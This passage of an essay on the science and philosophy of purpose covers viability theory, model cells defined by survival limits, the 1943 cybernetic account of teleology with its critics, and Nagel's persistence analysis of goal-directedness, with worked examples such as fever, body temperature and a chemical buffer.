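So far the equations have fixed what the system does next. Many systems have some choice, or someone has a choice on their behalf. A body can sweat more or less, and a doctor can give a drug or withhold it. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory for systems of this kind. According to Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, it began in 1976 as an attempt to put the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics. Chance became the formula

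x′(t) ∈ F(x(t)),

in which F(x) is no longer one velocity but the set of all velocities available in state x. Necessity became the requirement that x(t) ∈ K at all times, where K is the region the system must not leave.

The viability kernel of K is the set of states from which at least one available course keeps the system in K forever. If the system has no choice of course, the kernel is the set of states from which its only course stays in K. If it has a choice, it can start in the kernel and still leave K by taking the wrong course. The states from which every available course stays in K form a subset of the viability kernel, called the invariance kernel.

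A fever provides a simple case. Suppose that a patient's temperature T is 40 °C, that 42 °C is the limit, and that T is rising at r degrees per hour. Suppose also that sweating and treatment together can reduce r by at most 1 degree per hour each hour. If they do all they can, r falls to zero after r hours. Its average over that time is r/2, so the temperature rises by a further

r × r/2 = r²/2 degrees.

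If r is 2, the temperature rises another 2 degrees, just reaching 42 °C after two hours, and then begins to fall. If r is 3, it would have to rise another 4.5 degrees before it stopped climbing, but the limit is only 2 degrees away. The patient passes 42 °C after about 46 minutes, with the temperature still rising at 2.2 degrees per hour. Both patients start at 40 °C, so a single temperature reading at the start would not distinguish them.

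For a rising temperature, then, the kernel consists of the states in which

T + r²/2 ≤ 42.

The same formula gives the stopping distance of a car. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses it to find the states from which a moving object can still brake before it enters a forbidden zone. There is no such simple formula for the kernel of a robot arm, but *VBOC* (2023) describes a way to approximate that kernel.

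The patient at 40 °C with a rise of 2 degrees per hour is in the kernel, but treatment must begin immediately. If it begins half an hour late, the temperature is already 41 °C and will peak at 43 °C. The kernel also depends on what treatment is available. If an ice bath could reduce r by 3 degrees per hour each hour, the patient with a rise of 3 degrees per hour would peak at 41.5 °C and live. That patient's starting state, which was outside the kernel, would now be inside it, even though the state and the temperature limit are unchanged.

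### The tangency condition

One can't follow every possible course for ever to see whether it stays in a region. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that it is enough to check the velocities at the edge. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, states the result for a system with one velocity f(x) in each state. A solution that stays in the region starts from every state in it if and only if

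f(x) ∈ T_K(x) for every x in K.

Here T_K(x) is the contingent cone, the set of directions that lead from x without immediately leaving K. More exactly, a direction v belongs to the cone if there are steps hₙ shrinking to zero and directions uₙ approaching v such that every x + hₙuₙ is in K. In the interior of K, every direction belongs to the cone. On a smooth edge, only directions that point inwards or along the edge belong to it, so the condition fails exactly where McShaffrey and Beer's condition for death holds. The definition is this elaborate so that it also works at corners.

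When several velocities are available, at least one must qualify in each state. This is the viability theorem of Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*. The theorem also requires F to be well behaved, for instance by not changing abruptly from state to state.

In the fever example, the region of all states with T at or below 42 °C fails the test. A patient at exactly 42 °C with a rising temperature has no available velocity that points back inside, because treatment reduces the rate of rise but cannot immediately lower the temperature. The kernel passes because full treatment at its edge, the curve T = 42 − r²/2, moves the patient along the curve until the temperature stops rising, although any weaker treatment takes the patient out of the kernel.

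### A region in place of a goal

Aubin and Cellina thought that viability suited living and social systems better than optimal control, the mathematics of finding the course that scores best on some criterion. Optimal control assumes a decision maker who knows the future perfectly and chooses the whole course at the start. They wrote that systems evolving by Darwinian selection appear to have "neither aims nor targets nor desire to optimize some criterion". Such a system can take any course that stays within its constraints.

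Someone has to choose the viability region K, just as someone had to assign Ashby's limits, so this may not be a way to describe regulation without purpose, even though K contains no target state and no state in it counts as better than another. Aubin and colleagues are less strict about purpose in the later book. They suggest "to adapt to the environment" as an answer to what complex organisations and networks are for, and they count Cannon's homeostasis as an example.

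When no available course stays in K, one can restore viability by changing the dynamics, the constraints, or both. Changing the constraints may be sensible for a fishing quota or a budget. For the patient whose temperature is rising by 3 degrees per hour, an ice bath changes the dynamics. Raising the limit from 42 to 45 °C changes the constraints and also puts the patient in the kernel. Both changes restore viability in the mathematical sense, so it takes some knowledge of patients to see that only the ice bath helps.

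Himeoka, Horiguchi and Kobayashi (2024), in *A theoretical basis for cell deaths*, define a cell's state as dead if no control can bring it back to a living state. They hope to clarify cases such as bacteria that no longer grow in culture but may still be alive. The definition improves on a bare threshold because it depends on whether the cell can recover. But someone still has to specify the living states in advance, as in Ashby's displacement test.

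### A cell made of two molecules

McShaffrey and Beer's simplest model is small enough to show how limits and dynamics combine. The cell contains two kinds of molecule. Each forms from its own food, and each catalyses the formation of the other. With M₁ and M₂ for their concentrations, the equations are

dM₁/dt = 0.04 × 28 × M₂³/(4³ + M₂³) − 0.05 M₁

dM₂/dt = 0.04 × 6 × M₁³/(4³ + M₁³) − 0.05 M₂.

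The numbers 28 and 6 are the concentrations of the two foods, which stay constant, and the units are arbitrary. The fraction in each equation is close to 0 when the catalyst is scarce, reaches one half when its concentration is 4, and approaches 1 when it is abundant. The last term is decay, which removes 5 per cent of a molecule's concentration per unit of time. Equations of this form often describe networks of genes and enzymes, though the model is not meant to represent any particular organism.

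McShaffrey and Beer set the limits separately. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1. It also dies if M₁ + M₂ exceeds 20, because they assume that it then takes in too much water and bursts. The viability region is a triangle when M₁ is plotted against M₂.

Production exactly balances decay at two states inside the triangle. The state at (13.811, 4.686) is stable, so the cell returns to it after a small disturbance. The state at (4.008, 2.407) is a saddle, with a curve running through it. A cell that starts exactly on the curve approaches the saddle, but one that starts slightly off it eventually moves away. On one side of the curve the two molecules build each other up, and on the other both dwindle.

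Three starting points, worked out here from the equations, show the possible outcomes. At (5, 3), both molecules are produced faster than they decay, so their concentrations rise until the cell settles at the stable state. At (3, 2), both decay faster than they are produced, and as each becomes scarcer it makes less of the other, until one of them falls to 0.1. At (10, 9.9), the total is 19.9, just within the limit, but M₁ is growing by 0.55 per unit of time while M₂ shrinks by only 0.27, so the cell bursts almost at once.

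McShaffrey and Beer ran the model from a million starting points for up to 800 units of time and found one region of survival and three of doom, one for each limit. They then showed that the same map can be drawn without simulations. The ridge through the saddle separates the cells that survive from those that dwindle. The line between survival and bursting starts from the one point on the upper limit, (14.836, 5.164), where the state moves exactly along the boundary. A cell on that limit with more M₂ than this bursts, and one with less turns back. Running the equations backwards from this point traces the line through the interior. In a second model, in which the cell can move about, the same method revealed thin regions of doom that a million simulations per slice of the state space had missed.

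### Moving the limit

At the stable state, M₁ + M₂ is 13.811 + 4.686, or about 18.5. Suppose the modeller lowers the upper limit from 20 to 18 and leaves the equations unchanged. This change and the calculation that follows are not in McShaffrey and Beer's paper.

The stable state is now outside the region. The cell that starts at (5, 3) follows the same path as before, but it now bursts when its total reaches 18. No cell can survive by circling forever inside the new limits, because the decay terms make any patch of neighbouring states shrink in area at a constant rate of 0.1 per unit of time, and a standard theorem then excludes closed cycles. A cell that survives must therefore end at a balanced state inside the region, and the only one left is the saddle. The states that lead there lie exactly on the ridge. The smallest disturbance pushes a cell off the ridge, and the cell then dwindles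 or bursts, so no state survives robustly.

The cell's chemistry is the same whether the limit is 20 or 18. With a limit of 20, we would say that the cell regulates itself towards the stable state, but with a limit of 18, the same reactions kill it. If a system's goal were simply the state its dynamics lead to, the cell with the lower limit would have the goal of bursting. Its equations don't include the limit, so we can't tell from them whether the cell is maintaining itself.

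The modeller's choice matters less for the lower limits. Raising both from 0.1 to 1 makes the dwindling cells die sooner, but it kills no cell that starts above the new limits and would otherwise have survived. Any cell whose M₁ or M₂ is falling through 1 has less of both molecules than there is at the saddle, and is already beyond recovery. The equations determine where the point of no return lies, and the lower limits only determine how long after it the cell is declared dead. Without any limits, the dwindling cells would still collapse towards nothing, whereas the bursting cells, which die only because of the upper limit, would all end up at the stable state.

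The effect of moving the upper limit also depends on what the cell can do. McShaffrey and Beer's mobile cell lives between two foods that become more plentiful in opposite directions, and it moves towards the food for whichever molecule is scarcer. It can settle midway with 6.434 of each molecule, a total of about 12.9, so that state would still be safe if the upper limit were lowered to 18.

The third model has two cells, each with a single type of molecule whose concentration must stay between 0.1 and 10. By-products from each cell affect production in the other, and together the cells can settle at concentrations of 7.167 and 4.707. On its own, the first cell dies unless it starts at exactly 2.492. From any lower concentration it falls until the cell dies, and from any higher one it rises past 10. The equations also give the first cell a second steady state, at about 12.4 by a calculation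 made for this report, so raising its upper limit from 10 to 13 would let it live alone.

McShaffrey and Beer draw a different lesson from the pair. The state that keeps the first cell alive depends on both cells, although people usually think of homeostasis as a property of a single organism. In that state, the second cell's by-product holds the first cell's production to about two thirds of what it would be in isolation. Anyone who says that the first cell stays below 10 on its own has to explain why part of the mechanism is in the second cell.

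### What the number stands for

A real cell bursts for physical reasons, whatever limit a modeller writes down. Dissolved molecules draw water in through the membrane, and the cell swells until the membrane can stretch no further and tears. The model's limit of 20 is a rough stand-in for this process, since a real bursting point also depends on the fluid outside and the strength of the membrane. A modeller who lowers the limit to 18 may be describing a more fragile cell, which this chemistry really would kill. So the calculation shows that the equations for the two molecules do not contain the limit, but not that real cells have no limits of their own.

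McShaffrey and colleagues call limits extrinsic when the modeller defines and enforces them, and they find that nearly all cell models with explicit rules for death use extrinsic limits. An extrinsic limit can still be a good estimate of a real one. In a simulation of bacterial colonies by Skalnik and colleagues, a cell treated with the antibiotic ampicillin dies when a hole in its membrane exceeds a critical size. The programmers chose that size because a real bacterium with such a hole would rupture.

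However, physics does not always settle where the limit lies. In necrosis, the uncontrolled death of an injured cell, metabolism collapses, the cell swells, its membrane ruptures and the remains may calcify. These are all physical events, but researchers disagree about which of them is death. The cell biologist Shai Shaham has remarked that sometimes the only way to be sure a cell has died is to check that it has disappeared, which probably dates the death much too late. Biologists used to think that a cell was committed to dying once the outer membranes of its mitochondria (the structures that supply most of its energy) became porous. They have since found in experiments that a cell can recover if enough of its mitochondria survive to keep its metabolism going and to multiply again.

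Ampicillin kills bacteria by interfering with the construction of the cell wall, which normally keeps them from bursting. A bacterium exposed to the drug can burst in conditions it would otherwise survive. Its bursting point is a physical limit that the bacterium partly produces itself by continuing to build the wall. McShaffrey and Beer's equations have no term for a wall or a membrane, and their cell could not change its upper limit. For the limits to arise from the system's own dynamics, a model would have to include the process that makes the boundary.

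## The 1943 claim that purpose is negative feedback

Unlike McShaffrey and Beer's model, which includes the chemistry inside the cell, the best-known cybernetic account of purpose considers only what goes into a system and what comes out. Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist who had worked with Cannon at Harvard, wrote it with the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) argued that science needs the concept of purpose, that some machines are purposeful, and that teleology is behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

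The idea came out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, writes that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one.

### Judging a system from outside

Rosenblueth and his co-authors called their method behaviouristic. An observer records the changes an object produces in its surroundings (its output) and the outside events that change the object (its input), and ignores how it is built. Organisms consist largely of proteins and machines largely of metal, but the two can behave alike, so a single classification can cover both.

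The classification divides behaviour four times. Each row of the table applies only to behaviour that passed the test in the row above.

| Kind of behaviour | Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The object supplies the energy of its response | A running cat | A thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Purposeful | An observer may interpret it as directed at a goal | A person lifting a glass to drink | A roulette wheel, a clock |
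| Teleological | Signals from the goal guide it while it is going on | A target-seeking torpedo | A snake striking at a frog |
| Predictive | It aims at where the goal is going to be | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

Predictions can be of different orders. The cat has to foresee only the path of the mouse, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because smell gives it information about where to go but not about time. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought people might be capable of much higher orders of prediction than other mammals. They also granted that each division singles out one feature arbitrarily.

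The claim depends mostly on the definition of "purposeful". Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The definition does not restrict how an observer may interpret the behaviour, so a volcano's eruption would count as purposeful if a villager interpreted it as an attempt to bury the village.

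Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the phrase was vague and defended it with the example of voluntary action. A man who decides to drink does not order particular muscles to contract. He selects a purpose, and the movements follow automatically. The purpose of such an act, they wrote, is "a physiological fact" and not an arbitrary interpretation. That may well be true, but a physiological fact concerns what happens inside the man, which their method had set aside. They used two notions of purpose, one that an observer assigns and one that exists in the body, without showing that the two always agree.

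### Roulette, clock, gun and torpedo

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is useful to a casino only if it favours no number, so its makers design it "precisely for purposelessness". A clock's maker has a purpose and the clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed towards any final condition, since after reaching six o'clock it goes on to seven. People can use a gun for a definite purpose, but they can also fire it at random, so attaining a goal "is not intrinsic to the performance of the gun".

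A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism turns when the ship turns. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines "intrinsically purposeful", and contrasted them with a gun, which a gunner has to aim. The torpedo steers itself. They meant that reaching a target is part of how the torpedo works, not that it has a purpose of its own.

It does not follow that the goal is the torpedo's own. The navy chose the target, and a technician could make the same torpedo seek something else by changing its sensor, as with the filters on Ashby's light-seeking machine. Under the older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose, the torpedo's purpose is extrinsic.

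Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, objects that the 1943 usage strays so far from the original meaning of "intrinsic" that it is no longer clear what "extrinsic" would contrast with. This is a little unfair, since the gun provides a contrast, but that contrast is between two ways of hitting a target and has no bearing on whose target it is.

### Steering by error

Rosenblueth and colleagues used "feed-back" to mean control by "the margin of error at which the object stands" in relation to a goal. They defined teleological behaviour as purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. Strictly, they equated negative feedback with teleology, which was only one kind of purposeful behaviour. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful, but it is too fast for signals from the frog to correct it.

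"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" blurs its own distinction between purposeful behaviour with and without feedback by also saying that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". Nahas suggests that the paper uses "feed-back" loosely there, to mean a signal from the frog that triggers the snake's strike without guiding it. Either way, the claim that purpose is negative feedback is stronger than the paper's classification supports.

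The definition avoids the old worry about causes in the future, because the torpedo's present error turns its rudder. Rosenblueth and colleagues, however, wrote that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality" and declined to discuss causes. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes the causal argument they left out. It splits Aristotle's final cause into two components and links one of them, which is compatible with science, to the negative feedback loop.

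A medical case was the best sign that the idea could explain something. Wiener and Bigelow had noticed that a feedback machine sometimes overshoots its target, corrects too far the other way and swings more and more widely. Nahas relates that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients behave like this, and Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor. This condition often follows injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The patient has no obvious trouble at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings further with each correction and the water spills.

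A few lines of arithmetic, which are not in the 1943 paper, show how correcting an error can make it worse. Suppose that the hand is a distance e from where it should be, and that each correction moves it back by k times that distance. The new error is

e′ = (1 − k)e.

If k is 0.5, an error of 8 centimetres shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If k is 1.5, the hand overshoots but still settles, with errors of 8, −4, 2 and −1. If k is 2.5, the errors are 8, −12, 18 and −27, because each correction is in the right direction but so large that the error grows. Rosenblueth and colleagues inferred from the resemblance between patient and machine that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, a claim physiologists could test.

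The same patient is a problem for the definition. His feedback no longer reduces the error, and Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves said that badly damped feedback becomes positive at some frequencies. Yet they described the spilt water as an unfulfilled purpose, and they were surely right, since the man wants a drink the whole time. One could reply that the error still drives his movements, only badly. But then his goal is not the state his hand is approaching, and an outside observer needs another way to identify it.

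### Taylor's exchange with Rosenblueth and Wiener

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) examined the terms in the definition of purposeful behaviour one at a time and argued that it excluded almost nothing. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, a rock behaves whenever something moves past it. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "correlation" only once and did not define it. In ordinary usage it means a mutual relationship between two things, and any object stands in some relationship to any other. A "final condition" can be whatever state a process happens to end in. Together, these premises imply that any process that stops has reached a definite correlation with something, and that an observer may interpret the process as directed towards that correlation.

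Taylor then used the paper's own examples to argue against it, as Nahas recounts. A weighted roulette wheel tends to stop in the same place, and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January stops in exact correlation with the new year. By the paper's definition, both machines have become purposeful. The objection that nobody meant the clock to stop then appeals to people's intentions rather than the clock's behaviour. Taylor suspected that anyone who tried to identify an inanimate object's goal would end up relying on human purposes.

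The clock is the weaker example. It stopped at midnight by coincidence, and with a slightly stronger spring it might have run until one. A single run gives little evidence that a system is directed towards a goal. Observing how the system responds to interference is more informative, and Ernest Nagel's later account required this. The weighted wheel is harder to dismiss because it returns to the same place after every spin.

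Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year. They conceded that passive behaviour can also be purposeful, and gave the compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel as examples. But they kept their method and insisted that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act", without any study of the acting object's internal structure. They imagined a car following a man down a road with the evident purpose of running him over. In their view, an observer would analyse the car's behaviour in the same way whether a person or a system of mechanical sensors and controls was steering it.

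The concession created a problem for the 1943 claim. A compass needle swings back to north because the earth's magnetic field turns it, and no part of it registers an error. If the needle has a purpose, it is hard to deny that a pendulum has one too. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, thinks we can readily tell a woodpecker hunting for grubs from a pendulum returning to rest.

The needle also shows how little an outside observer can learn about feedback. A pointer with a sensor and a motor could swing in exactly the same way, but only the pointer would be using an error signal. This problem got little attention at the time. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that the critics attacked the black-box method and the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition.

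In his rejoinder, Taylor admitted that the reply had removed some difficulties and that he should have said what he meant by purpose. He also allowed that we infer other people's purposes from their behaviour. But an agent does not have to watch his own behaviour to discover what he is trying to do. The driver of the car knows whether he means to kill the man or only to frighten him, even though the car may follow the same path in both cases until the last moment. On Taylor's view, behaviour is purposeful only if the agent desires something and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used these words broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

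I think Taylor was right to separate the evidence for a purpose from what the purpose consists in. The car example does not refute his point.

But Taylor's own account requires both a desire and a belief, which would mean that most homeostasis has no purpose. A woman who sweats in her sleep has no desire to lose heat and no belief about what sweat does, even in his broad sense.

### Missing goals and surplus goals

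In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further problems that apply even when everyone agrees that the behaviour has a purpose. One is that the goal may not exist, as when a cat waits at a mousehole with no mouse inside. Rosenblueth and colleagues had written that "some signals from the goal are necessary" to direct behaviour, but a goal that does not exist cannot send signals.

The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had described a similar case in 1918. Someone hunting for a pin is not responding to any particular pin, and may carry on hunting when there is no pin to find. This case challenges theories that treat purpose as adjustment. Perry had reviewed several of them in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* in 1917, with the thermostat as one example. He doubted that they were enough, because a response can compensate for a change without occurring for the sake of compensating.

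The phrase "signals from the goal" fits even a thermostat badly. On a freezing night with a window open, the boiler may run until morning without getting the room above 14 °C. The only signal comes from the cold air, since the goal of 20 °C is not a thing in the room. Rosenblueth and colleagues' second formula avoids this difficulty by defining the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", but it requires someone to do the interpreting.

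Scheffler also objects that the same behaviour may fit several goals equally well. A torpedo that closes in on a ship is also closing in on the propeller, the propeller's noise and the crew. Reaching any of these would be a final condition in which the torpedo reaches a definite correlation with another object, and its path does not show which one is the goal.

An experimenter can narrow down what a system is seeking by separating things that normally occur together. In the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers behind them, and German acoustic torpedoes steered for the noisemakers. This suggests that the torpedoes were seeking noise, not ships. A torpedo that hit a noisemaker had failed by the standard of the German navy, which wanted to sink the ships, but not by the standard of its own steering mechanism. Experiments of this kind can show which quantity a system controls, but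 not which standard of success is right.

### Who sets the reference?

The natural reply to Scheffler is to place the goal inside the system. William Powers, an American control theorist, held that organisms act to keep their perceptions matched to internal reference signals, which specify what they should perceive. A person hunting for a pin has a reference for holding one, which her current perception does not match. She keeps looking until it does or until the reference changes, whether or not a pin exists. The reference also narrows the candidate goals, since it specifies a value for one perception and not for everything that happens to accompany it.

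William T. Powers claimed that such a mechanism can have "inner purposes in the full humanistic sense", which he thought earlier researchers had missed. The International Association for Perceptual Control Theory reproduces the claim on its page *William T. Powers*. In 1978, Powers blamed a series of "blunders" for the failure of cybernetics to give psychology new directions.

Powers's reply handles the missing pin well and explains how the patient with purpose tremor can want a drink that he keeps spilling. However, it gives up the 1943 method, because a reference signal is part of the system's internal organisation. It also works only for systems that have such a signal. The research on body temperature suggests that a body can hold a steady temperature without storing a target for it. If so, either that regulation has no goal or having a goal does not require an internal reference.

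Something also has to set the reference signal. In a car's cruise control, an example from *The Things We Do*, the driver sets it. Powers proposed that in living things, higher control loops set the references for lower ones. The driver's reference for speed might depend on when she wants to be home, which might depend on something else. The series cannot go on for ever, and Powers thought that it ended in references that an organism inherits.

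This places the source of the goal inside the organism, but a goal can come from inside a system without being the system's own. Suppose engineers add a camera to the car, so that a second circuit reads the speed signs and sets the cruise control. The reference speed now comes from inside the car, but the car has no more stake in its speed than before. Adding a third circuit to adjust the second would not change this.

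Perry had looked to learning for the missing ingredient. He argued that when an animal tries different actions until one works, a "higher propensity" keeps it trying and determines what counts as success, so the actions it selects really are means to an end. This is a better candidate than simple feedback because it distinguishes the end from the ways of reaching it. But the homeostat also worked by trial and error, and Ashby had set its standard of success.

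### Jonas on serving a purpose and having one

Hans Jonas made the ownership of goals central to his 1953 critique of cybernetics. He imagined a torpedo with a human pilot, who uses it to achieve his own purpose. If a sensor and a steering mechanism replace the pilot, they do the work of his eyes and hands but have no purpose in doing it. The torpedo as a whole still serves a purpose, but Jonas saw no reason to think that it acquires one of its own when the pilot leaves.

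This cannot be the whole argument, because a thing can serve someone else's purpose and also have purposes of its own. A couple might have a child so that someone will take over the farm, and the child may serve that purpose and still have her own. Jonas therefore needed a further reason to deny that the torpedo has a purpose, and his reason was that it has no needs.

Cyberneticists described an animal as a set of sensors and effectors joined by feedback. Jonas objected that sensing and moving do not explain why the animal moves at all. A cat chases a mouse because it is hungry and will starve if it never eats, while a torpedo in storage has no such need. Jonas traced this difference to metabolism.

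He also claimed that no mechanistic account could explain need, and that we recognise it in other creatures only because we are alive ourselves. His argument does not establish this. The torpedo example shows that a loop between sensing and moving is not enough for need, but some other arrangement of mechanisms might be.

The 1943 account best explains how behaviour reaches a goal. It explains why a torpedo can follow a ship that changes course, how the cat differs from the amoeba, and why a damaged cerebellum might spoil a movement without paralysing the arm. But the goal has to be given in advance. The explanation works equally well whether the navy, a driver or an observer supplies the goal. It also works whatever happens to the system when it reaches the goal, even if, like a torpedo hitting its target, the system is destroyed.

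But a system's self-destruction does not by itself settle whose goal it was pursuing. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and people who agree that the sting had a purpose may still disagree about whether the purpose was the bee's or the colony's.

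## Goal-directedness as persistence under disturbance

Several theorists of the 1950s and 1960s agreed with Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow that goal-directedness is a physical property that organisms and machines can share, but they did not require a feedback loop. They defined a system as directed at an end if it reaches that end from many starting points and after many disturbances, whatever the mechanism. This definition suits a body that regulates its temperature without storing a target. The difficulty is that many things return to the same state after a disturbance, including a ball in a bowl.

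### Matching the response to the circumstances

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), called the pattern directive correlation. In a football penalty, for example, the kick determines the ball's path and, because the goalkeeper sees the kick, the direction of her dive. She saves the ball if she dives to the side it goes to, and concedes a goal if she dives to the other. Her dive is directively correlated with the ball's path if, over a range of possible kicks, each kick would lead her to dive to the same side as the ball.

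The definition requires that a response R and a circumstance E both depend on an earlier event, and that for every value of that event within some range, R and E together lead to a later outcome G, although other pairings of R and E would not. One save may be luck, since a goalkeeper who always dives left will stop some shots, so the definition also covers what would have happened if the striker had kicked the other way. It does not require correction during the dive, so it can also cover the snake's strike.

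The Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite proposed a simpler criterion in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). For a system in a given initial state, he defined the variancy as the collection of all the sets of outside conditions in which the system would reach the goal. He called the system's behaviour plastic if the variancy has more than one member. A clockwork car that can reach a door only across a bare, level floor has a very small variancy, while a cat has a larger one because it can also get there across a carpet or around a chair.

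### Nagel's conditions and the temperature of the blood

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the fullest account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in lectures in 1977. He asked for plasticity, meaning that the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. He also asked for persistence, meaning that it compensates for changes that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), reconstructs the formal version. Let S be the system and G the state it is supposed to seek, and let the variables A, B and C describe the condition of its parts. S is directed towards G if it meets four conditions:

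1. S is in G at some time t₀.
2. If any one of the variables changed while the others stayed the same, S would leave G. Nagel called such a change a primary variation.
3. For every primary variation within a certain range, the other parts change in such a way that S is in G, or on its way there, at a later time t₁.
4. The variables are independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible, within limits, with any values of the others at that moment.

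To apply this to blood temperature, let S be a resting human body and let G be a core temperature between 36.3 and 37.3 °C. Let A be the rate at which heat escapes through the skin for each degree of difference from the air, which depends on how wide the skin's blood vessels are. Let B be the heat that sweating removes and C the heat that the body produces. Nagel also allowed a variable for the environment, so let F be the temperature of the air. When heat gains and losses balance, the core temperature is

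T = F + (C − B)/A.

To illustrate the conditions with round numbers, suppose the air is at 27 °C and the body produces 100 watts of heat, does not sweat, and loses 10 watts for each degree by which the core is warmer than the air. The core is then at 27 + 100/10, or 37 °C. Suppose a drug narrows the blood vessels and A, the heat loss per degree, falls to 8 watts. If nothing else changed, the core would warm to 27 + 100/8, or 39.5 °C, so this is a primary variation. A healthy body starts to sweat, and if the sweat removes 18 watts, the core settles at 27 + 82/8, or about 37.3 °C, just within G. Suppose instead that the air cools to 17 °C. If the body did not respond, the core would eventually fall to 27 °C, but the vessels narrow and the muscles shiver. With A at 8 and heat production at 156 watts, the core settles at 36.5 °C.

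The four conditions do not refer to a set point, an error or a sensor. Patrick Suppes's 1980 *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* emphasises that the analysis uses no specifically biological notions either. If the analysis succeeds, biologists explain goal-directed processes in the same way that physicists explain things. The analysis also makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, because one system can compensate for a wider range of variations than another. The human body, for example, can keep its temperature stable only within a limited range of conditions, which a humid heatwave exceeds.

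The analysis depends on which state is chosen as G. Tugby notes that Nagel required G to be distinctive of the system, not just a state it happens to be in. That requirement seems reasonable, but we can apply it only if we already have a view of what kind of system S is. Similarly, Ashby had to name the species before he could look for its essential variables.

### Persistence without success

A definition based on reaching the goal works poorly for systems that never reach it. Scheffler's missing mouse was one such case, and another is his dog that is trapped in a cave and paws at the door. If nobody opens the door, the dog's behaviour contains no successful paths to count.

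Nagel sometimes put his account in terms of what a system would do. If water flooded the blood, he wrote, the kidneys, muscles and skin would adjust their activity. The equivalent claim about the dog is that it would leave if someone opened the door. But if it were freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold and stay in, even though it had been trying to get out a moment before. One could add "provided that its goal does not change", but then the definition of a goal uses the word "goal". Tugby thinks there is a deeper problem, because the dog's goal may be what makes the claim about the open door true, in which case the claim can't explain what the goal is.

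This problem is easier to avoid for blood temperature than for the dog. A man would sweat in a hotter room because of the properties of his nerves and glands, which a physiologist can describe without mentioning a goal. Deliberate action is harder to fit into an account of goals as persistence. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that people whose first attempt fails sometimes try another way, but sometimes change their goal or give up. Someone who gives up learning the violin after a week did have the goal of learning it. So persistence is not necessary for having a goal, at least in people, whereas critics of Nagel's account have mostly asked whether it is sufficient.

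### The ball, the pendulum and the buffer

If someone pushes a ball up the side of a bowl, it rolls back and eventually settles at the bottom. This happens with pushes in any direction and of many strengths. A pendulum set swinging by a gust of wind also comes to rest at its lowest point. Each system can reach its end state by many paths and returns to it after a disturbance.

A buffered solution does something similar with acidity. Take a litre of water containing 0.1 moles of acetic acid and 0.1 moles of its salt, sodium acetate. Its pH (a measure of acidity, in which lower numbers are more acidic) is

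pH = 4.76 + log₁₀([acetate]/[acetic acid]) = 4.76.

Adding 0.01 moles of a strong acid to a litre of pure water would lower the pH from 7 to 2. In a litre of the buffer, acetate takes up nearly all the added hydrogen ions and becomes acetic acid, so the pH falls only to 4.76 + log₁₀(0.09/0.11), or 4.67. If G is a pH between 4.5 and 5, the solution stays in G when a little acid or alkali is added. Larger additions can push it out of G, just as a heatwave can overwhelm the body's ability to regulate its temperature.

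Hardly anyone thinks that the ball is trying to reach the bottom or that the solution wants to keep its pH. Nagel admitted that without a further condition his account would cover "well nigh all processes" that restore an equilibrium, which he thought would make the concept superfluous. To exclude such cases, he required the variables to be independent.

### Could the response have been wrong?

If someone holds a pendulum 10 degrees from the vertical, gravity pulls it back with a force of about 17 per cent of its weight. Under the laws of mechanics, the angle determines that force. The pendulum can't respond with the wrong force, so the disturbance and the response are not independent. The goalkeeper, by contrast, can dive the wrong way. The laws of nature also allow the body to respond wrongly, as heavy drinking can leave the blood vessels in someone's skin wide open on a freezing night.

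Nagel's own example was the Watt governor, which has two weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position, so the two vary together only because an engineer has connected them.

Requiring the variables to be independent captures something real about regulation, but whether a buffer meets that requirement depends on the timescale. Once the solution has settled, any two of the concentrations of acetate, acetic acid and hydrogen ions fix the third, so the variables are not independent. Before the added acid has reacted, many other combinations are possible, and the reaction then brings the concentrations to equilibrium. The body also passes through mismatched states before its responses catch up. It takes minutes and the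 buffer takes a tiny fraction of a second, but that difference seems too slight to decide which of them has a goal.

It is also unclear which variables must be independent of which. Bedau tried six versions of the condition, some proposed by Nagel's defenders, and found a counterexample to each.

| Version of the condition | Case it gets wrong |
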